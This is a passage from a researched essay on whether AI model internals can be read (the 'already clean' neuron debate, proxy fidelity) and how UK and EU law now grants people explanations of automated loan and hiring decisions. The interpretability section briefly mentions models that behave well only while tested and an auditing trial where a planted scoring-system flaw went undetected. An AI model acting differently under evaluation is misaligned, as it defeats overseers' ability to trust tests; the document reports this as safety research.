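Sparse autoencoders and NLAs are both based on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the Circuits work now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was mostly wrong. Cammarata re-examined the examples that had persuaded the field. *Zoom In* had described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. The neuron for cats and cars was responding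 to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate.

The essay also covers current language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent oddities were extensions of the main job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

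Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings.

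Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Understanding most neurons individually may not be enough to explain a model's answer, which depends on many thousands of them acting together. Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

Three studies in November tested parts of the claim:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, found neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In the model they tested for sparsity, they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that were in use, and the prediction error rose by just 2.9%.
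- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

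One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows why the two sides can disagree about the same neuron. The neuron responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. The neuron therefore has a single job when judged by its output, even though its inputs suggest two unrelated ones.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a compromise in which superposition occurs in the residual stream, the running total through which a language model's layers pass information, but not in the neurons. If this is right, researchers could read individual neurons directly but would still have to untangle the residual stream.

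Cammarata seems to have shown that researchers gave up on neurons too early. This finding makes a model's parts easier to study, but it does not yet explain how a leading model reaches its decisions. Goodfire found similar results in open models with trillions of parameters, so size alone may not be the obstacle. But testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

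### Why a clean result does not clear a model

Barez and colleagues surveyed the field to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The successes they list include finding circuits for specific tasks, such as working out which person a sentence refers to, and for arithmetic in very small models. They also describe using interpretability to edit a model's knowledge, steer its behaviour and monitor it. But methods for understanding models have lagged behind what the models can do, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that matter most, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

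They list "proxy fidelity", or how well a substitute represents the original model, among the open problems. Sparse autoencoders and the imitations used in circuit tracing are proxies, much like the simpler models Christie described in 2020. The proxy for the hypothetical lender's model left out the rule on debt, so an inspector who examined only the proxy would have concluded that debt did not affect the lender's decisions.

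The same thing happened in the auditing trial. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that clearly represented flaws in the scoring system, so the agent could see an odd habit but not its cause. A dangerous feature found in a proxy is worth investigating, but finding none doesn't show that the model is safe, because the proxy may have missed the relevant part. Reading the original neurons would avoid this particular problem, which is a good reason to hope that Cammarata is right.

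### Two forecasts with dates

Unlike Christie, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set a date. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, set the company a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That deadline has not passed. NLAs have already helped to find real faults, including the one behind the replies in Russian. But the success rate on a planted problem was only 12% to 15%, which is far from reliable, even though the researchers in that trial knew there was something to find.

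In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a particular choice. The survey defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Only about a fifth of those who answered thought it more likely than not. So far the majority looks right. Specialists are the main users of the best tools, which are too expensive for routine use and produce explanations with errors that an ordinary user could not detect.

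Amodei's goal is easier to reach than the complete explanation Christie doubted. A doctor, similarly, can detect most diseases without understanding everything about the body. Anthropic could therefore succeed in 2027 without proving her wrong. The survey question is closer to what concerned Parliament in 2020, since a person refused a loan needs the true reason for that decision rather than a complete account of the system.

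## What became of the legal demand for explanations?

People refused a loan or a job by an automated system now have a clearer legal right to the reasons than they did in 2020, in both the UK and the EU. The UK strengthened this right while making such decisions easier to automate, and the right still does not apply if a human played a meaningful part in the decision. Christie's fifth expectation, that the law on explanations was weak, is therefore partly out of date. Her sixth, that most other accountability measures were still only proposals, needs less revision.

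### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR still applied in the UK in 2020. Article 22 banned decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or another law authorised it. Under the first two exceptions, people could ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Other articles required organisations to disclose such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71 mentioned an explanation of the decision itself, and recitals are introductory notes that help courts interpret the law but create no rights of their own.

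Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that the right did not exist. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. Organisations must give some of the "meaningful information" when they collect a person's data, before there is any decision to explain, so the three argued that the phrase could only refer to a general explanation. The drafting history supported this reading, since the European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final negotiators left it in the recital.

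Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it. At a minimum, it should enable them to exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went in can work out why it decided as it did. Anyone who knows the hypothetical lender's two thresholds can explain every refusal, but the argument is less convincing for deep learning, where knowing the general method may not be enough to explain a particular result.

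Christie cited both papers for the statement that recitals are not legally binding, so her readers could not tell that Selbst and Powles thought the right existed anyway. She did report that the ICO held a position close to theirs, that people must get an explanation if their right to meaningful information is to work.

### What the 2020 guidance asked for

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published in May 2020, went further than the law. Its advice covered decisions that AI assisted as well as those it made alone, and described six kinds of explanation: the reasons for the decision, who was responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation had done about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's wider impact.

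*Part 2*, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's volume for technical teams, says that an organisation can find most of this in its own records. But it can give the reasons only if it understands the model, so the guidance preferred interpretable models. Organisations that used a black box anyway were to extract explanations with supplementary tools. Tools of this kind later performed poorly in tests on complex models.

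The guidance was never a statutory code and describes good practice rather than legal duties. But it has outlasted the version of Article 22 it accompanied. In October 2026 the regulator still listed it among the guidance it was building on, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

### From a ban to permission with safeguards

On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes this change, together with looser rules on reusing data to train AI, as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

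Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use special category data, such as health or ethnicity. For other personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three old exceptions and can usually rely on any ordinary legal ground, including its own legitimate interests. This change probably matters more to employers than to lenders, because a lender could often argue that a contract made its automated checks necessary, while an employer sifting hundreds of applications would have found that harder. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers add to the rules by regulation.

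In return, the organisation must have measures in place that

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

The last three closely resemble the old safeguards. The first is new and addresses the central issue in the 2017 dispute, because the binding text now requires information about decisions already taken about a particular person. But Parliament wrote "information", not "explanation", so much depends on how the regulator and the courts interpret the word.

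The regulator has interpreted it generously. In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it tells organisations that repeating their privacy notice is not enough. They must give a concise explanation of the rationale for the decision about this specific person. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.)

### What a refused applicant can now demand

If the lender's system, without human involvement, refused a loan to the hypothetical applicant with £28,000 of income and £12,000 of debt, the draft guidance would require the lender to tell the applicant what the decision was, how the system reached it and what its practical effect is. The ICO's loan example suggests that the applicant might need to know which data the system used, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified. The lender would also have to explain how to challenge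 the decision, preferably when communicating it.

The applicant might then reply that £4,000 of the debt was repaid last month and ask for a person to review the decision. The reviewer should have the authority to change it, access to the original data and enough training to understand the system's limitations. Random spot checks by staff don't count as this kind of review. The lender has one month to act on the request and can take two more if the case is complex. The applicant has no right to the loan, and the four safeguards don't entitle them to access the model itself.

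Rijo explains that the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The concise rationale is a "must", while listing the factors that contributed to the decision and using a system that leaves an audit trail of its key decision points are both "shoulds".

The most demanding "must" in the draft guidance is that organisations understand the rules their system applied, or the factors that influenced it, well enough to explain them. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the draft as making explainability a legal requirement, and notes that this will be hard to meet with complex models. A lender whose system applies two thresholds can comply with a one-sentence explanation. If the lender used a neural network, it would probably rely on SHAP or a similar method, and might give the applicant a misleading reason. The ICO's chapter on safeguards contains no test of whether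 an explanation matches what the system computed, so an organisation could follow the guidance in good faith and still mislead people.

### Decisions with a human somewhere in them

Experts told POST in 2020 that few significant decisions were fully automated. The figures in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, mostly support that claim. Only 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, although the figure was 10% for large firms. In financial services, 55% of AI applications involved automated decisions of some kind, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous.

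But businesses supplied these figures themselves, and some may not recognise when they are making automated decisions. The ICO published research on hiring, *Recruitment Rewired*, alongside the draft. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) says that many employers with automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates, and that several did not know or acknowledge that they were doing so. A summary on the legal site Mondaq adds that employers did not consistently give candidates a way to challenge a decision.

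The ICO has responded by defining human involvement strictly. A person has to review the decision actively before it takes effect, and a token sign-off isn't enough. The ICO also reads "significant" broadly. It says organisations that can't tell which of their decisions are significant should apply the safeguards to all of them, and the law firm Burges Salmon notes that the ICO's examples now include dynamic pricing and algorithmic recommendations. Another firm, Slaughter and May, explains that the safeguards don't cover systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards to accept.

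The four safeguards do not apply when a person has properly considered the case. If a clerk at the lender weighs the system's score along with other information and then refuses the loan, the applicant does not get them, even if the score was the main reason. Some of the people Christie cited wanted the law to cover such cases, but UK law still does not.

### The guidance and the code are both late

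The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026 and, according to Arnold & Porter, expected to publish the final version that summer. It had not done so by 17 August. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", so the March text was probably still a draft. The Information Commission had taken over from the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a government announcement.

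The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, under regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026. The code must include a part on children's data. In 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the ICO had promised a code within a year, covering explainability and redress among other things. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter, now expects the code to take effect in 2027.

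It is unclear how much difference the code will make. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, describes it as non-binding guidance on existing obligations, with the contents left to the regulator. Arnold & Porter stresses that courts will have to take it into account and that the regulator must have regard to it in enforcement. The 2020 guidance never had that status. Both descriptions of the code can be right, because an organisation would not break the law merely by departing from it, but would need to justify doing so if a refused applicant took it to court.

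### Two rulings in Luxembourg

The EU kept Article 22, and its Court of Justice has interpreted it in favour of the individual. The first case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender refused her credit, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

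In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how the agency had reached the score. The ruling covers many refusals that a person at the bank formally signs. It did not settle how far trade secrets limit the explanation.

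That question came up in C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Austrian courts found that Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, had to give her meaningful information about the logic behind it. The city authorities in Vienna then declined to enforce that ruling because they thought the company had already told her enough. Her appeal reached the Court of Justice.

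In February 2025 the Court decided that the right to meaningful information is a right to an explanation. The legal publisher Chambers summarises the ruling as confirming a right to a "genuine explanation" of the logic and results of automated decisions. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

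This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter had proposed, so the Court more or less recommended her remedy even though it rejected her reading of the law. For the hypothetical applicant, "£2,000 more income and £2,000 less debt" might well be enough. Users of proxy models could have more trouble with the words "actually applied". The proxy that left out the lender's debt rule would give ten people a false reason for their refusal, and it is hard to see how that could comply.

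Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access if it would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled this out. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests in each case. The person may still never see the details, but the company no longer makes the final decision. Christie had listed commercial sensitivity as a reason companies might not explain their systems, and that reason is now weaker in the EU.

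UK courts may take both rulings into account but do not have to follow them. UK law still gives people a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", so an applicant in the UK could make CK's argument, but might not win.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a human has reviewed as well as solely automated ones. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system, in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and public benefits. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Some of Christie's sources had been asking for this, although an explanation of the system's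 role may contain little about how the model works.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and the member states both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for these uses. The Commission's proposal postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not change the date for Article 86, so the right would formally exist from August 2026 but have little to apply to before the end of 2027.

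### Is the looser UK regime a good trade?

Supporters of the UK approach can point to speed, consistency and better detection of fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for finding fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The old ban was also awkward because a company could often get round it with a consent box, and ticking a box to get a loan gave a person very little protection. The new safeguards apply whatever legal ground the organisation uses, and they include giving people information about the decision.

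The evidence that the old law held businesses back is weaker. The ICO cites a survey in which 37% of UK business leaders had no plans to adopt AI, largely because the regulation was unclear. That is a reason to make the rules clearer, but the new regime has so far made them less clear because it lacks final guidance.

Opponents object that a ban protects people who don't know that a machine has judged them, while safeguards mostly help those who find out, understand the explanation and complain. The recruitment research suggests that many job applicants never find out. Complaining may not achieve much either. In June 2026, critics accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and called its new sorting process a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). In a government survey, 91% of UK adults said they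 had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, though this doesn't show that they want a ban.

The new UK law is probably at least as good as the old one for a loan applicant who is willing to contest a decision, but it is probably worse for a job applicant who hears nothing after an automated screening.

### Registers, impact assessments and audits

Christie's wider accountability measures matter more under a regime like this, because they do not depend on individuals complaining. Of these, the UK has made most progress with public registers. The government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 as a voluntary scheme, under which public bodies publish a description of each algorithmic tool and its purpose. Since 2024, central departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to do this for tools that significantly influence decisions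 affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly.

Compliance was poor at first, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the register in January 2025. By November there were more than 100, according to the ICO, including records of tools for scoring risk in Universal Credit claims and choosing which tax cases to investigate. The compliance rate is unknown because there is no reliable count of the tools in use. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and does not cover private companies. A benefit claimant can usefully learn from a record that a tool exists, but not why it flagged their claim.

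Impact assessments were less new than the note implied. In 2020, data protection law already required one for any use of personal data likely to put people at high risk, a duty Christie did not mention. The ICO's recruitment research found that many employers skipped these assessments or did not deal adequately with the risks the assessments identified. The broader algorithmic impact assessment she described, which would look beyond data protection, is still not a general legal duty in the UK. The government's long-promised AI Bill could have created one, but it had not appeared by November 2026, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) noted.

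There is no general duty to have an algorithm audited either. The regulator can inspect how an organisation uses personal data, and the 2025 Act lets it order a report from an approved expert. The regulator has also audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools with their agreement, and in 2024 it published almost 300 recommendations to them. But a company can still buy and use such a tool without any outsider having examined it.
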